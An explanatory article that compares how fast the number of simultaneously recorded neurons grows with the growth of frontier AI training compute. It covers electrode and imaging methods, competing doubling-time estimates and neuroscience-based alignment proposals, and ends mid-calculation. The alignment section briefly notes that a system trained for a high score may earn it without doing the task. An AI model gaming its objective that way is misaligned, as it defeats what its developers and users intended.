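# The growth of simultaneous neural recording compared with the growth of AI training compute

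## Two growth rates and the question they raise

Simultaneous neural recording means measuring the activity of many individual nerve cells at once in one living animal or person. Neuroscientists first recorded single cells in the brain in the 1950s. They can now follow thousands of cells at once, and with some methods about a million. Over a much shorter period, AI developers have increased the amount of computation used to train their most capable ("frontier") models. Both quantities have grown roughly exponentially. By the best-known estimate, the number of neurons recorded at once doubles about every seven years, while the computation used to train frontier language models doubles about every five months.

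Some researchers hope that a better understanding of the brain will help make advanced AI safe. For them, the gap between the two growth rates is a concern because advanced AI may arrive before that understanding does.

### Neurons, spikes and how to record them

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and a mouse's brain has about 100 million. Each neuron receives signals from others, mostly across tiny junctions called synapses. When the combined input shifts the voltage across its outer membrane far enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and passes the signal on to other cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) traces this picture to the English physiologist Edgar Adrian, who recorded from a single sensory nerve fibre in the 1920s with a primitive amplifier. He found that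 neurons signal in discrete pulses, which become more frequent when the stimulus is stronger. Neurons also influence one another through slower chemical signals, but recording a neuron usually means detecting when it spikes, or something close to that.

The most direct way to record neurons' activity is electrophysiology, which uses electrodes. An experimenter inserts fine wires or a silicon probe into the brain, and each contact picks up the small voltage changes, or spikes, that nearby neurons produce when they fire. Because one contact often picks up several cells, software must then work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. Electrodes time spikes to about a millisecond, but they detect only the cells right beside them, and inserting them damages some tissue.

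Calcium imaging records neurons with a microscope instead of electrodes. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. Researchers use a virus or selective breeding to give neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. They then film the cells, usually through a small window in the skull. The film shows where each neuron is and can include a great many of them. But it shows calcium rather than voltage, and calcium signals are slow. One widely used indicator protein, GCaMP7f, takes about 60 milliseconds to rise to half its full brightness and about 150 milliseconds to fall back by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Newer indicators rise within a few milliseconds but still fade much more slowly than a spike.

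Voltage imaging also uses a microscope and a fluorescent indicator, but the indicator sits in the neuron's membrane and its brightness follows the voltage. This makes single spikes visible, along with smaller voltage changes that never lead to a spike. However, the signal is faint. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a change of 100 millivolts, roughly the size of a spike, alters a voltage indicator's brightness by 2 to 50%, whereas a calcium indicator's brightness can change by more than 1,000%. Imaging at high speed therefore requires a lot of light, which harms the cells, so most sessions last minutes rather than hours.

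The methods differ enormously in how many neurons they cover and how often they sample each one. *From Neurons to Cognition* (Roth and Ding, 2020) lists typical figures for rodent experiments. The largest recordings Zanichelli and colleagues found five years later are far bigger, partly because some come from other animals.

| Method | What it detects | Typical number of neurons at once (Roth and Ding) | Typical samples per second (Roth and Ding) | Largest recordings (Zanichelli and colleagues) |
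|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Voltage changes near the cell | About 20 to 300 per probe | More than 1,000 | Several thousand neurons |
| Calcium imaging | Calcium entering the cell | About 10 to 1,000 | 5 to 25 | About a million neurons in mouse cortex, at about one sample per second |
| Voltage imaging | Voltage across the membrane | About 10 | 200 to 4,000 | Tens of thousands of neurons, in larval zebrafish |

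Electroencephalography (EEG) reads voltages from the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. Neither belongs in this count, because each of their measurements pools the activity of hundreds to millions of neurons.

Recording is only one part of neuroscience. Other researchers map the brain's wiring from preserved tissue, study behaviour, or build theories. "Recording-based neuroscience" here means the part that learns about the brain from measured neural activity. This is the part whose progress might be limited by how quickly the number of recorded neurons grows.

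### Doubling time and training compute

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. If the doubling time is *D* years, then over *T* years the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(T/D).

Setting *T* to 1 gives the growth in a single year. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated how fast the number of simultaneously recorded neurons had been growing, and *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) gives their doubling time as 7.4 years. The yearly factor is 2^(1/7.4), or about 1.10, which means growth of roughly 10% a year.

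*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and their hardware, puts the doubling time for the training compute of frontier language models at 5.2 months. That is 12/5.2, or about 2.3, doublings a year, so training compute grows about fivefold annually (2^2.3 ≈ 5). A tenfold increase requires about 3.3 doublings, which take about 25 years for simultaneous neural recording and 17 months for AI training compute.

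These conversions assume that each rate holds steady. They describe only how fast each quantity grows, not how large it is today or how large it would have to become to be useful for a given purpose.

The quantity on the AI side is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training consists of repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (a floating-point number is the format in which computers usually store decimals). It is a total, not a number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it as the operations required to train the final version of a system, which excludes abandoned trial runs and any use of the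 finished model. Analysts follow it closely because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It is an input to AI development, as the number of recorded neurons is an input to neuroscience.

### Why brain recordings might help with alignment

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because instructions and training targets capture intentions only imperfectly. A system trained to achieve a high score may find a way to get it without doing the task. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) says AI systems should "do what we mean, not what we say". It calls this aim specification, which is close to alignment as used here.

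Their roadmap examines a range of proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Its basic idea is that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and often cooperate. Those abilities depend partly on how the brain is built and how it learns. If researchers knew how the brain produces them, they might be able to build similar abilities into a machine.

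Perception is the most concrete example of this. Image-recognition systems can fail in ways that no person would. In one example from the roadmap, a change to a photograph too slight for a human to notice leads a model to confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. An AI agent that acts in the world with such perception is a hazard, even if its goals are good. Mineault and colleagues therefore consider recording from an animal's visual neurons while it looks at thousands of images, and training an artificial network to predict how each neuron responds. The trained network is a digital twin of part of the visual system. Researchers could examine the twin in detail, look for what makes biological vision so hard to fool, and try to transfer it to AI. This approach depends directly on neural recording because the twin learns from the recorded responses.

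Other researchers look to the brain for values and social instincts. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) collects statements from participants in an August 2025 workshop. In one, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly, and that humans harnessed those instincts when they domesticated animals. He suggests that the same instincts could inspire ways to align AI. Ali Minai, an engineer who also works in neuroscience, wants to use what is known about animal drives and emotions to design AI agents that are cooperative by nature, "dogs, not wolves". Neither says how much of the necessary understanding would have to come from recordings, though Minai expects much of it to come from psychology and evolutionary biology.

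Two further proposals would use the brain more directly. The essay *Neuroscience and Alignment* favours decoding human values from the brain or, more likely, whatever generates them. Developers already train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a procedure called "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which a person would look at a model's output while equipment recorded activity in brain regions involved in judging value. That activity would help steer the training. Signs of confidence could determine how much weight a rating gets, and signs of a negative emotional reaction could count against an output.

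The most ambitious hope is to copy a whole mind through whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the need for the same internal causes with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Recordings would help build an emulation by showing how neurons behave, which a wiring map alone does not reveal, and would provide activity against which to check the finished model. Some supporters of emulation expect that an AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

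An obvious objection to all of this is that human brains are not especially safe. People wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept that a wholesale copy would reproduce these faults, so they argue for copying only robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. Selective copying suits a project that extracts one principle from the visual system. It suits emulation less well, because an emulation would copy the faults too, and Mineault and colleagues call the idea of steering one afterwards speculative.

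### The argument that the findings will come too late

Suppose that the hopes are sound and that recordings could in principle teach us something useful for alignment. They would still have to do so in time. In its simplest form the argument against relying on them goes like this:

1. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once grows slowly.
2. AI grows fast.
3. So by the time recordings yield findings that could help to align advanced AI, developers will already have built it.

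People within the field share this complaint. The online summary of the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI safety* describes as "common and justified" the criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI on the timescale that matters. It adds that AI is advancing far faster than recording is growing. It argues that neuroscience has to speed up, with heavy investment in recording tools and data, and that the means to do so now exist. A funder or a young researcher looking at the same two growth rates might conclude instead that the effort should go elsewhere.

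Which of them is right depends on what one counts, how much is needed and by when. The number of recorded neurons may or may not be a good measure of what neuroscientists learn, and training compute may or may not be a good measure of what AI can do. A digital twin of one visual area needs far less data than an emulation of a human brain. The deadline could be when the first very capable systems arrive, or a later point when developers can still change how they build them.

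## How fast the number of recorded neurons doubles

The figure of about seven years comes from a survey that Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published in 2011. Since then, other researchers have added newer studies to the data and fitted different curves. Their doubling times for electrodes range from 3.6 to 7.4 years, and those for imaging are all about two years or less. The electrode estimates draw largely on the same data, so most of the disagreement comes from how people select studies and what kind of curve they fit.

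### The 2011 survey

Stevenson and Kording gathered 56 studies from about five decades, starting with single-electrode recordings in the 1950s. According to Musacchio's February 2026 retrospective, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they plotted the largest number of neurons recorded at once in each era. The points fell roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the count by the same factor.

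On such a scale a straight line means exponential growth. If *N* is the number of neurons and *t* is the year, the line has the equation

ln N = at + b,

where *a* is the growth rate and *b* sets the height of the line. The doubling time is ln 2 / *a*, or about 0.693/*a*. Stevenson and Kording's growth rate was about 0.094 a year, which gives 7.4 years. Their margin of error was 0.4 years either way, so the range runs from 7.0 to 7.8. That margin covers only the slope of a straight line through those 56 studies. It does not allow for the possibility that the line should bend, or that someone else would have picked different studies.

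The two compared the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. As Musacchio stresses, they presented the trend as a regularity that depended on continued invention. Separate improvements had kept it going, including better electrode manufacture, denser wiring, and faster hardware for capturing and storing data. They also listed things that could stop it. Electrodes push tissue aside, fluorescent indicators can be toxic and fade under light, and spike sorting gets harder as the number of cells rises.

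Most of the paper was about how larger recordings would affect data analysis, including how well a model can predict one neuron's spikes from those of its neighbours. It also forecast that, if the trend continued, physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years. The authors thought this feasible even in 2011, given existing wire arrays and the rapid development of calcium imaging.

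### How the forecast turned out

The forecast's 15 years run from 2011 to 2026. In 2015, the review *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* reported that electrodes could follow hundreds of neurons. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2022) already considered the forecast sound in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. Meshulam and Bialek (2024) wrote in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* that about 1,000 cells were accessible "almost routinely" in many brain areas and species.

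Much of this progress is due to Neuropixels, a family of hair-thin silicon probes with hundreds or thousands of recording sites. Thousands of laboratories have used them, according to *Hair-thin probes advance brain research across species*, a news item from the European Animal Research Association (EARA). Estimates of how many neurons the probes can record at once vary. EARA's item gives hundreds, the University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior* gives hundreds to thousands, and *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) gives about 1,000 even for advanced probes. The largest electrode recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 contained several thousand neurons.

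The forecast was about right for a good experiment with electrodes and somewhat low for the best ones. If imaging counts, it was far too low, since calcium imaging has reached about a million neurons in mouse cortex. Large totals in the news do not always refer to simultaneous recordings. For example, EARA describes a map of mouse brain activity based on more than 620,000 neurons, which the International Brain Laboratory assembled by combining recordings from 139 mice.

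The forecast's success is weaker evidence for the 7.4-year doubling time than it may seem. At that rate, the number of neurons grows by a factor of 2^(15/7.4), or about 4.1, in 15 years, so a trend line that reaches 1,000 neurons in 2026 was at about 245 in 2011. The same line passes through a single neuron in about 1952, which fits the early history. From 245 neurons in 2011, a doubling time of 5.2 years would have led to about 1,800 by 2026, 4.5 years to about 2,500, and 3.6 years to about 4,400. Electrode recordings in 2026 range from hundreds of neurons to several thousand, which is compatible with all four doubling times. Choosing between them requires looking at the whole series of studies.

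### Later estimates

Stevenson has continued his survey on his lab's web page *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which covers electrode recordings from about 1950 onwards and where readers can submit missing studies. Its introduction still gives a doubling time of about seven years, although Stevenson has since revised his estimate to six. Engineers working on Neuropixels have quoted 6.7 years for the historical trend. They also wrote that their chip-making process would allow the number of measured neurons to double every 12 months, which is much faster than any of the later fits for electrodes.

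Urai and colleagues added newer electrode studies and a separate series for optical imaging to Stevenson's data (Urai 2021, *largescale_recordings*). They extended the 2011 line to the present rather than calculating a new doubling time. The newer electrode recordings fit the line, while imaging had grown faster than it predicted.

Patrick Mineault, later the first author of the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI safety*, fitted new curves to these data in 2021 on his blog xcorr. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had asked why progress should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some technologies seem to speed up over time, so that their doubling time shrinks. A common example is computing power per dollar over more than a century.

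Mineault first assumed a constant growth rate but used a different statistical method, Poisson regression, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years for electrodes. That curve fitted the early decades badly. When he allowed the growth rate to increase over time, the curve fitted much better and implied that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 years by 2021, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. For imaging, he found a doubling time of a little less than two years but warned that this number could "swing wildly" as more data came in. Stevenson replied with his own reanalysis, which used slightly different models and gave doubling times between 4.5 and 5.6 years for electrodes.

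The most thorough update, *NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024), found doubling times of 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrophysiology and 1.6 ± 0.2 years for calcium imaging. Mineault and his co-authors started with all 44,000 neuroscience abstracts posted up to September 2024 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before journal publication. The language model GPT-4o picked out 513 papers whose abstracts pointed to unusually large recordings or to new methods for making them. It then extracted the number of neurons in each recording from the full texts, and Mineault checked the results by hand. The team combined these papers with the lists of Stevenson and Kording and of Urai and colleagues, then dropped any paper if ten earlier papers had already reported higher counts, which left 151. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the counts from 1990 onwards, separately for each recording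 method.

In the same year, however, Meshulam and Bialek reproduced the plot by Urai and colleagues and concluded that progress with electrodes over the last decade had followed "essentially the same pace" as before, with a doubling time of 7.4 years. They thought only imaging had accelerated dramatically. They judged this from the existing plot and did not make a new fit.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Doubling time in years | Growth over ten years at that rate |
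|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording (2011) | 56 studies since the 1950s | Straight line through the logarithm of the counts | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 2.6-fold |
| Stevenson's update | Electrode studies | Revision of the 2011 estimate | 6 | 3.2-fold |
| Neuropixels engineers | Historical trend | Quoted figure | 6.7 | 2.8-fold |
| Mineault, xcorr (2021) | Electrode studies listed by Urai and colleagues | Poisson regression, constant growth | 4.5 | 4.7-fold |
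| Mineault, xcorr (2021) | The same | Accelerating growth | 3.6 by 2021 | 6.9-fold |
| Mineault, xcorr (2021) | Imaging studies | Negative binomial regression | Just under 2 | More than 32-fold |
| Stevenson's reply (2021) | Electrode studies | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 | 3.4- to 4.7-fold |
| Urai and colleagues (2022) | Stevenson's data, extended | 2011 line carried forward | 7.4 still holds for electrodes | 2.6-fold |
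| *NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024) | Electrode studies after 1990, near the record | Bayesian straight-line fit to the logarithm | 5.2 ± 0.2 | 3.8-fold |
| *NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024) | Imaging studies after 1990, near the record | The same | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 76-fold |
| Meshulam and Bialek (2024) | Plot by Urai and colleagues | Judgement from the plot | 7.4 still holds for electrodes | 2.6-fold |

Publications from 2026 repeat older doubling times instead of fitting new ones. Musacchio uses 7.4 years, and *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* gives about 1.5 years for optical imaging, citing earlier work.

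Zanichelli and colleagues compare the state of the art in 2008 and 2025, which allows a rough check without curve-fitting. Over those 17 years, electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons to several thousand. If that was a tenfold increase, the doubling time was 5.1 years, and if it was twentyfold, 3.9 years. Calcium imaging in mammals and fish went from a few thousand neurons to about a million, doubling roughly every two years. Voltage imaging went from hundreds to tens of thousands, doubling about every 2.6 years if the increase was a hundredfold. The starting and end points are vague, so the electrode figures could easily be off by a year, but they are still closer to the estimates of four to five years than to 7.4.

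### Why the same history gives different answers

The estimated doubling time depends on the statistical method. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts treats errors as ratios, so an estimate of 5 neurons for a study that recorded 10 is as bad as an estimate of 500 for a study that recorded 1,000. Poisson regression, which was designed for counts of random events such as the calls a switchboard receives in an hour, uses the counts themselves, so an error of 500 neurons matters far more than an error of 5. In effect, each study influences the curve in proportion to its size, and a recording of 1,000 neurons has about 100 times the influence of a recording of 10. Since nearly all the large recordings are recent, the Poisson fit mostly reflects recent growth.

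To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the record stood at 4 neurons in 1990, 8 in 2000, 32 in 2010 and 256 in 2020. It doubled once in the first decade, twice in the second and three times in the third, so growth was speeding up. Fitting a constant growth rate to these four numbers by each method gives the following results.

| Year | Invented count | Straight line through the logarithms | Poisson regression |
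|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 8 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 2010 | 32 | 45.3 | 42.2 |
| 2020 | 256 | 181.0 | 249.5 |
| **Doubling time** | | **5.0 years** | **3.9 years** |

The straight line misses all four points by the same factor, about 1.4. It falls 75 neurons short in 2020, but on a logarithmic scale that is no worse than being about one neuron short in 1990. The Poisson fit nearly hits the 2020 value and is off by a factor of more than three in 1990, where the error amounts to fewer than three neurons. The reason lies in the conditions that a Poisson fit has to satisfy. If μ is the fitted count for each year, then

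Σ(N − μ) = 0 and Σt(N − μ) = 0.

The first condition means the fitted counts must add up to the same total as the real ones. Here the total is 300, of which 256 come from the last study.

A third researcher might let the growth rate rise steadily over time. That curve passes through all four points exactly, and its doubling time in 2020 is 2.9 years. The same four numbers can therefore give a doubling time of 5.0, 3.9 or 2.9 years, depending on the method. The real estimates fall in the same order, with straight lines giving 5.2 to 7.4 years, Poisson regression 4.5 and accelerating growth 3.6. If the invented counts had been 4, 16, 64 and 256, with two doublings in every decade, all three methods would have given 5.0 years. So a large gap between the methods is a sign that growth has not been steady.

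This does not make the Poisson result better. Poisson regression assumes that the scatter around the curve is roughly the square root of the expected count, so if the expected count for a year is 1,000, most studies should fall within about 30 of it. Counts from real experiments differ several-fold, depending on the probe, the brain area and the animal. Mineault ran into this problem with the imaging data and switched to a negative binomial model, which allows much wider scatter. He kept the Poisson model for electrodes, and the narrow interval of 3.5 to 3.7 years depends on that choice, so the true uncertainty is almost certainly larger.

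The **start date** has a similar effect. In the invented example, leaving out 1990 shortens the straight-line estimate from 5.0 years to 4.0. The roadmap's fit begins in 1990 and Stevenson and Kording's begins in the 1950s, which alone could account for much of the difference between 5.2 and 7.4 years. There is a good case for the later date, because a line that starts in the 1950s averages over decades in which people worked with quite different tools. Meshulam and Bialek note that several groups recorded pairs of neurons in the 1960s, but that systematic efforts to record many at once began only in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, engineers borrowed methods from chip manufacture to make arrays of 100 silicon needles. Stevenson's web page traces the first simultaneous recording back further, to a frog's nerve in 1929, and adding that point would make the line flatter and the doubling time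 longer.

Data sets also differ in whether they describe record-breaking or typical studies. Records can rise faster than ordinary practice, and they tend to rise simply because more laboratories are trying. Thousands of laboratories now have suitable probes. The roadmap drops any paper that ten earlier papers had beaten, which keeps its data close to the record. However, this rule removes fewer studies of ordinary size from the early years, when few earlier papers existed, than from recent years. This probably makes growth look somewhat faster than it was.

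The way researchers found the papers may have the same effect. Stevenson relied on a hand-made list and on suggestions from readers, who are more likely to notice an impressive recording than an average one. The roadmap's automated search targeted large data sets and new recording methods, and it covered only the years since bioRxiv opened in 2013. The team relied on the older lists for the 1990s and 2000s. Searching recent years more intensively will tend to turn up more large recordings from those years.

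Finally, the doubling time depends heavily on whether **imaging** is counted. Urai and colleagues report that imaging has overtaken electrodes in the number of neurons recorded. A single line through both methods would therefore bend sharply upwards where imaging takes the lead, even if neither method had changed its pace. Papers sometimes fail to separate the two. *From calcium imaging to graph topology* mentions electrode arrays and fast microscopes together, then gives a doubling time of seven years since 1960 for both. Starting from one neuron in 1960, that rate gives fewer than 400 by 2020, yet the same article describes a recording of 10,000 neurons by microscope. Descriptions of the 2011 survey also differ. Musacchio describes its studies as extending to optical techniques, while Urai and colleagues plot its original data as electrophysiology.

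Meshulam and Bialek saw a steady pace where Mineault saw acceleration, which is less surprising given how many choices are involved. Over ten years, a doubling time of 7.4 years gives 2.6-fold growth and one of 5.2 years gives 3.8-fold growth. These differ by a factor of only about 1.5, and experiments within a single year differ by more than that, so nobody could reliably tell the two rates apart from the last decade of a plot.

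Growth in electrode recordings does seem to have sped up since the early decades, but it is harder to know whether this will last. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in the roadmap's data came from one type of device, Neuropixels probes with several shanks. One very successful invention can raise the numbers for some years without changing the long-run trend, and in the data so far this would look much like a lasting acceleration. Imaging has a broader industrial base. Mineault attributes its faster growth to the markets for phone cameras, fibre optics and laser ranging, which have made good light sensors cheap.

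The estimates are also not fully independent, because they share data. Urai and colleagues started from Stevenson's table, Mineault fitted their version of it in 2021, and the roadmap merged both lists and added new papers. An error in the older data would affect all of them.

### Projections to 2035

The roadmap extends its two trends to 2035. If they hold, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace by then, and calcium imaging should reach 10 million.

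These numbers come from the fitted lines, which can be far from the current records. Working backwards from 10,000 neurons in 2035 at 5.2 years per doubling gives about 2,300 neurons for 2024, consistent with the electrode recordings of that time. For imaging, the same calculation at 1.6 years per doubling gives about 85,000 neurons for 2024, but the best recordings were already approaching a million, thanks to light beads microscopy, which images several depths almost at once. Starting from that record instead of the trend line would give more than 100 million neurons in 2035, about as many as a mouse has. The imaging projection is also very sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. Growth over ten years is 47-fold with a doubling time of 1.8 years and 141-fold with 1.4 years.

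For electrodes, the main uncertainty is whether growth will keep accelerating. Mineault's accelerating curve from 2021 projects an average of a million neurons per recording by 2045. The roadmap's steady trend, extended from 2035 to 2045, gives about 38,000. Both curves fit the past data fairly well, but their projections for 2045 differ by a factor of 26. Mineault noted that his projection ignored any limit on what electrodes can do and any new technology that might replace them.

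The roadmap also suggests that money could change the trend. It describes a two-year doubling time for electrophysiology as "structurally feasible", given enough funding and a concerted effort. That is a goal for funders, and no series of electrode recordings has yet grown that fast for long.

### Which figure to use

Stevenson and Kording's doubling time of 7.4 years is still a good summary of electrode recording since the 1950s, and "about seven years" is accurate enough for most purposes. That estimate describes the present less well. The best single figure for the recent pace of the largest electrode recordings is 5.2 years, with a plausible range of about 4.5 to 6. A doubling time of 5.2 years is also the sensible choice for projecting a decade ahead. Mineault's 3.6 years is useful as an optimistic scenario, but it depends too much on the shape of his curve to be the central estimate.

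The best available estimate of the doubling time for the largest imaging counts is 1.6 years, and a more cautious estimate is two years. Extrapolating either far into the future requires checking how many neurons the animal has. Because the growth in AI training compute is recent, the estimates from 1990 onwards make a fairer comparison than an average going back to the 1950s. Any such comparison should give the electrode and imaging figures separately because, as Meshulam and Bialek caution, recording from a given number of neurons has come to mean different things as the methods have diversified.

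## What a count of recorded neurons measures

The number of simultaneously recorded neurons is only a count of cells. It leaves out how often a method samples each cell, whether it can detect single spikes, how long the recording lasts and how much of the brain it covers. If one microscope records 10,000 neurons at one sample per second and another records 10,000 at 200 samples per second, the counts are equal, but the second microscope takes 200 times as many measurements in the same time.

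### How probes and microscopes arrive at their counts

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a version of the Neuropixels probe that surgeons have used in human patients has 960 recording sites along a 10-millimetre shank. Its electronics can read 384 of them at once, more than 10,000 times a second. A spike usually reaches several neighbouring sites and is strongest at the nearest, so each neuron leaves its own pattern across the probe. Spike-sorting software detects spikes, groups those with similar patterns and treats each group as one neuron, or "unit".

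A unit does not always correspond to one neuron. The software can group two cells with similar patterns as one unit, or split one cell into two units if its pattern changes as the tissue moves. Researchers discard doubtful units, so the final count depends partly on how strict they are. Very quiet neurons tend to be missed altogether. Some neurons in mice fire less than once in 1,000 seconds, which gives the software almost nothing to group. Experimenters insert several probes to reach larger counts. The Allen Institute for Brain Science typically uses up to six per mouse, and such recordings capture between several hundred and a few thousand units at once.

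The recording of about a million neurons in mouse cortex used light beads microscopy, which Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*. It is a form of two-photon microscopy, in which an infrared laser makes the calcium indicator glow only where the beam is focused. The microscope builds an image by moving this focus through the tissue, and scanning one depth after another is slow.

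The laser used by Demas and colleagues fires 4.7 million pulses a second, or one about every 213 nanoseconds. The glow from each pulse fades within about 7 nanoseconds, so most of that interval would normally go unused. The team used mirrors to split each pulse into 30 copies, called "beads", which arrive 6.7 nanoseconds apart and focus at 30 different depths. The arrival time of the returning light shows which depth it came from. All 30 beads take about 200 nanoseconds, so they fit before the next pulse. The microscope can therefore scan about half a millimetre of depth in the time it would otherwise need for a single layer, at 141 million points a second.

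The team also spaced these points as widely as they could. In tests, software found cell bodies about as well with points 5 micrometres apart as with a finer grid, but did worse at wider spacings. With 5-micrometre spacing, the microscope recorded 1,065,289 neurons across both halves of a mouse's cortex, 2.2 times a second for nine minutes. Over a smaller area, it recorded 207,030 neurons 4.7 times a second.

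As with electrodes, the count depends on software. Demas and colleagues set their program to look for the number of cells expected at a standard density of 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, then kept those with a plausible size and a clear enough signal. At that density, the volume would hold about 1.5 million neurons. The mice made the indicator only in neurons that excite others, so the count excluded inhibitory neurons. The timing is also coarse, because the microscope returned to each cell every 455 milliseconds and the indicator takes about half a second to fade.

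### Voltage imaging in 2026

The largest voltage-imaging recordings come from larval zebrafish, whose brains are transparent. In *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026) describe voltage imaging as the only viable way to record spikes from many neurons at once in such small animals, because inserting multiple electrodes is not feasible.

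*Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports recordings that sample about 85% of the brain's volume 200.8 times a second. The light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin slice of the brain from the side while a camera photographs it, then moves on to the next. Thirty slices at that rate require about 6,000 images a second, and widely used scientific cameras capture about 400 at the necessary image size, so the team split the image between two much faster cameras. To avoid moving the heavy main lens, they shifted the focus with a mirror that weighs about a hundredth of a gram.

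A spike changes the brightness of the team's indicator by only about 10%, so moving stripes caused by blood flow can spoil the signal. In four fish, the software found between 17,419 and 25,552 probable neurons. After excluding the regions with stripes, the team kept 12,935 to 19,039, or up to a quarter of the roughly 78,000 neurons in the brain. The group had earlier reported 25,000 to 33,000, based on one fish.

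When the fish saw ultraviolet light, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual centre, fired in sequence from the outer side of the tectum towards the middle over about 200 milliseconds. The recording was fast enough to capture this order. Whole-brain calcium imaging at one sample per second would cover more neurons, but it would show all of these becoming active in the same frame.

The numbers are much smaller in mice. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes FlatMux, a microscope presented in July 2026 by the laboratory that developed light beads microscopy. Mirrors split its laser into 28 beads that scan the tissue in parallel, with the same delay of 6.7 nanoseconds between pulses. In one case it recorded 180 neurons at once, compared with around 10 in typical earlier voltage imaging. It can also film neurons 500 micrometres deep,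 or take up to 2,000 frames a second. The team filmed two layers of cortex at once while stimulating a mouse's whiskers, and showed that neurons in layer 4 fired before those in layers 2 and 3 above it.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that recorded more neurons than FlatMux, following over 300 in mouse cortex at 400 samples a second for more than 20 minutes. *A versatile, positive-going voltage indicator that enables accessible two-photon recordings in vivo* reports recording 154 neurons at 256 frames a second with another fast microscope, which Zhong, Natan and colleagues (2025) presented in *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo*. So several groups can now record between 150 and 300 neurons in an awake mouse with voltage imaging, which is a big step for the method but still well below what electrodes achieve. Adam Cohen of Harvard University,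 who was not involved in FlatMux, told Makin that its cost and complexity would have to come down before many laboratories could use it.

### The information rate

Zanichelli and colleagues combine the number of neurons and the sampling speed in one measure, the information rate. If a recording follows *N* neurons and takes *f* useful samples per second from each, the rate is

R = N × min(f, 200).

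The second factor is *f* or 200, whichever is smaller. Without this cap, the measure would count the tens of thousands of raw voltage readings that an electrode takes each second, most of which serve only to detect and sort spikes. At 200 samples a second, each sample covers 5 milliseconds.

A calcium recording of one million neurons, each sampled twice a second, has an information rate of 2 million samples a second. An electrode recording of 5,000 neurons, at the cap of 200 samples a second per neuron, has a rate of 1 million. The calcium recording covers 200 times as many neurons but collects only twice as many samples a second. The table shows the same calculation for the recordings above and for a typical calcium recording of a zebrafish.

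| Recording | Neurons at once | Samples per second, after the cap | Information rate (samples per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage imaging, larval zebrafish (August 2026, largest) | 19,039 | 200 | 3.8 million |
| Light beads microscopy, both halves of mouse cortex | 1,065,289 | 2.2 | 2.3 million |
| Electrodes, example of a very large recording | 5,000 | 200 | 1.0 million |
| Light beads microscopy, part of one half of mouse cortex | 207,030 | 4.7 | 0.97 million |
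| Calcium imaging, larval zebrafish | 70,000 | 1 | 0.07 million |
| Voltage imaging, mouse cortex (2024) | 300 | 200 | 0.06 million |

The best zebrafish recording yields more samples per second than the million-neuron mouse recording, with less than a fiftieth of the neurons. Even the recording from the fish with the fewest usable neurons yields slightly more, at 2.6 million samples per second.

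However, the order depends on the cap. At 400 samples a second per neuron, the electrode recording of 5,000 neurons in the worked example would tie with the recording of one million. At 1,000, the electrodes would lead by 5 million samples a second to 2 million, and at 30 they would trail by 150,000 to 2 million. How much time resolution is useful depends on the question. A study of which neurons respond to a picture may need little, but a study of how one neuron drives another needs a lot.

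A sample is also not a fixed amount of information. Neurons in rodent cortex fire about 4 times a second on average, so at 200 samples a second about 98% of the samples contain no spike. If the chance of a spike is *p* = 0.02 and each sample is independent of the others, a sample carries at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ≈ 0.14 bits,

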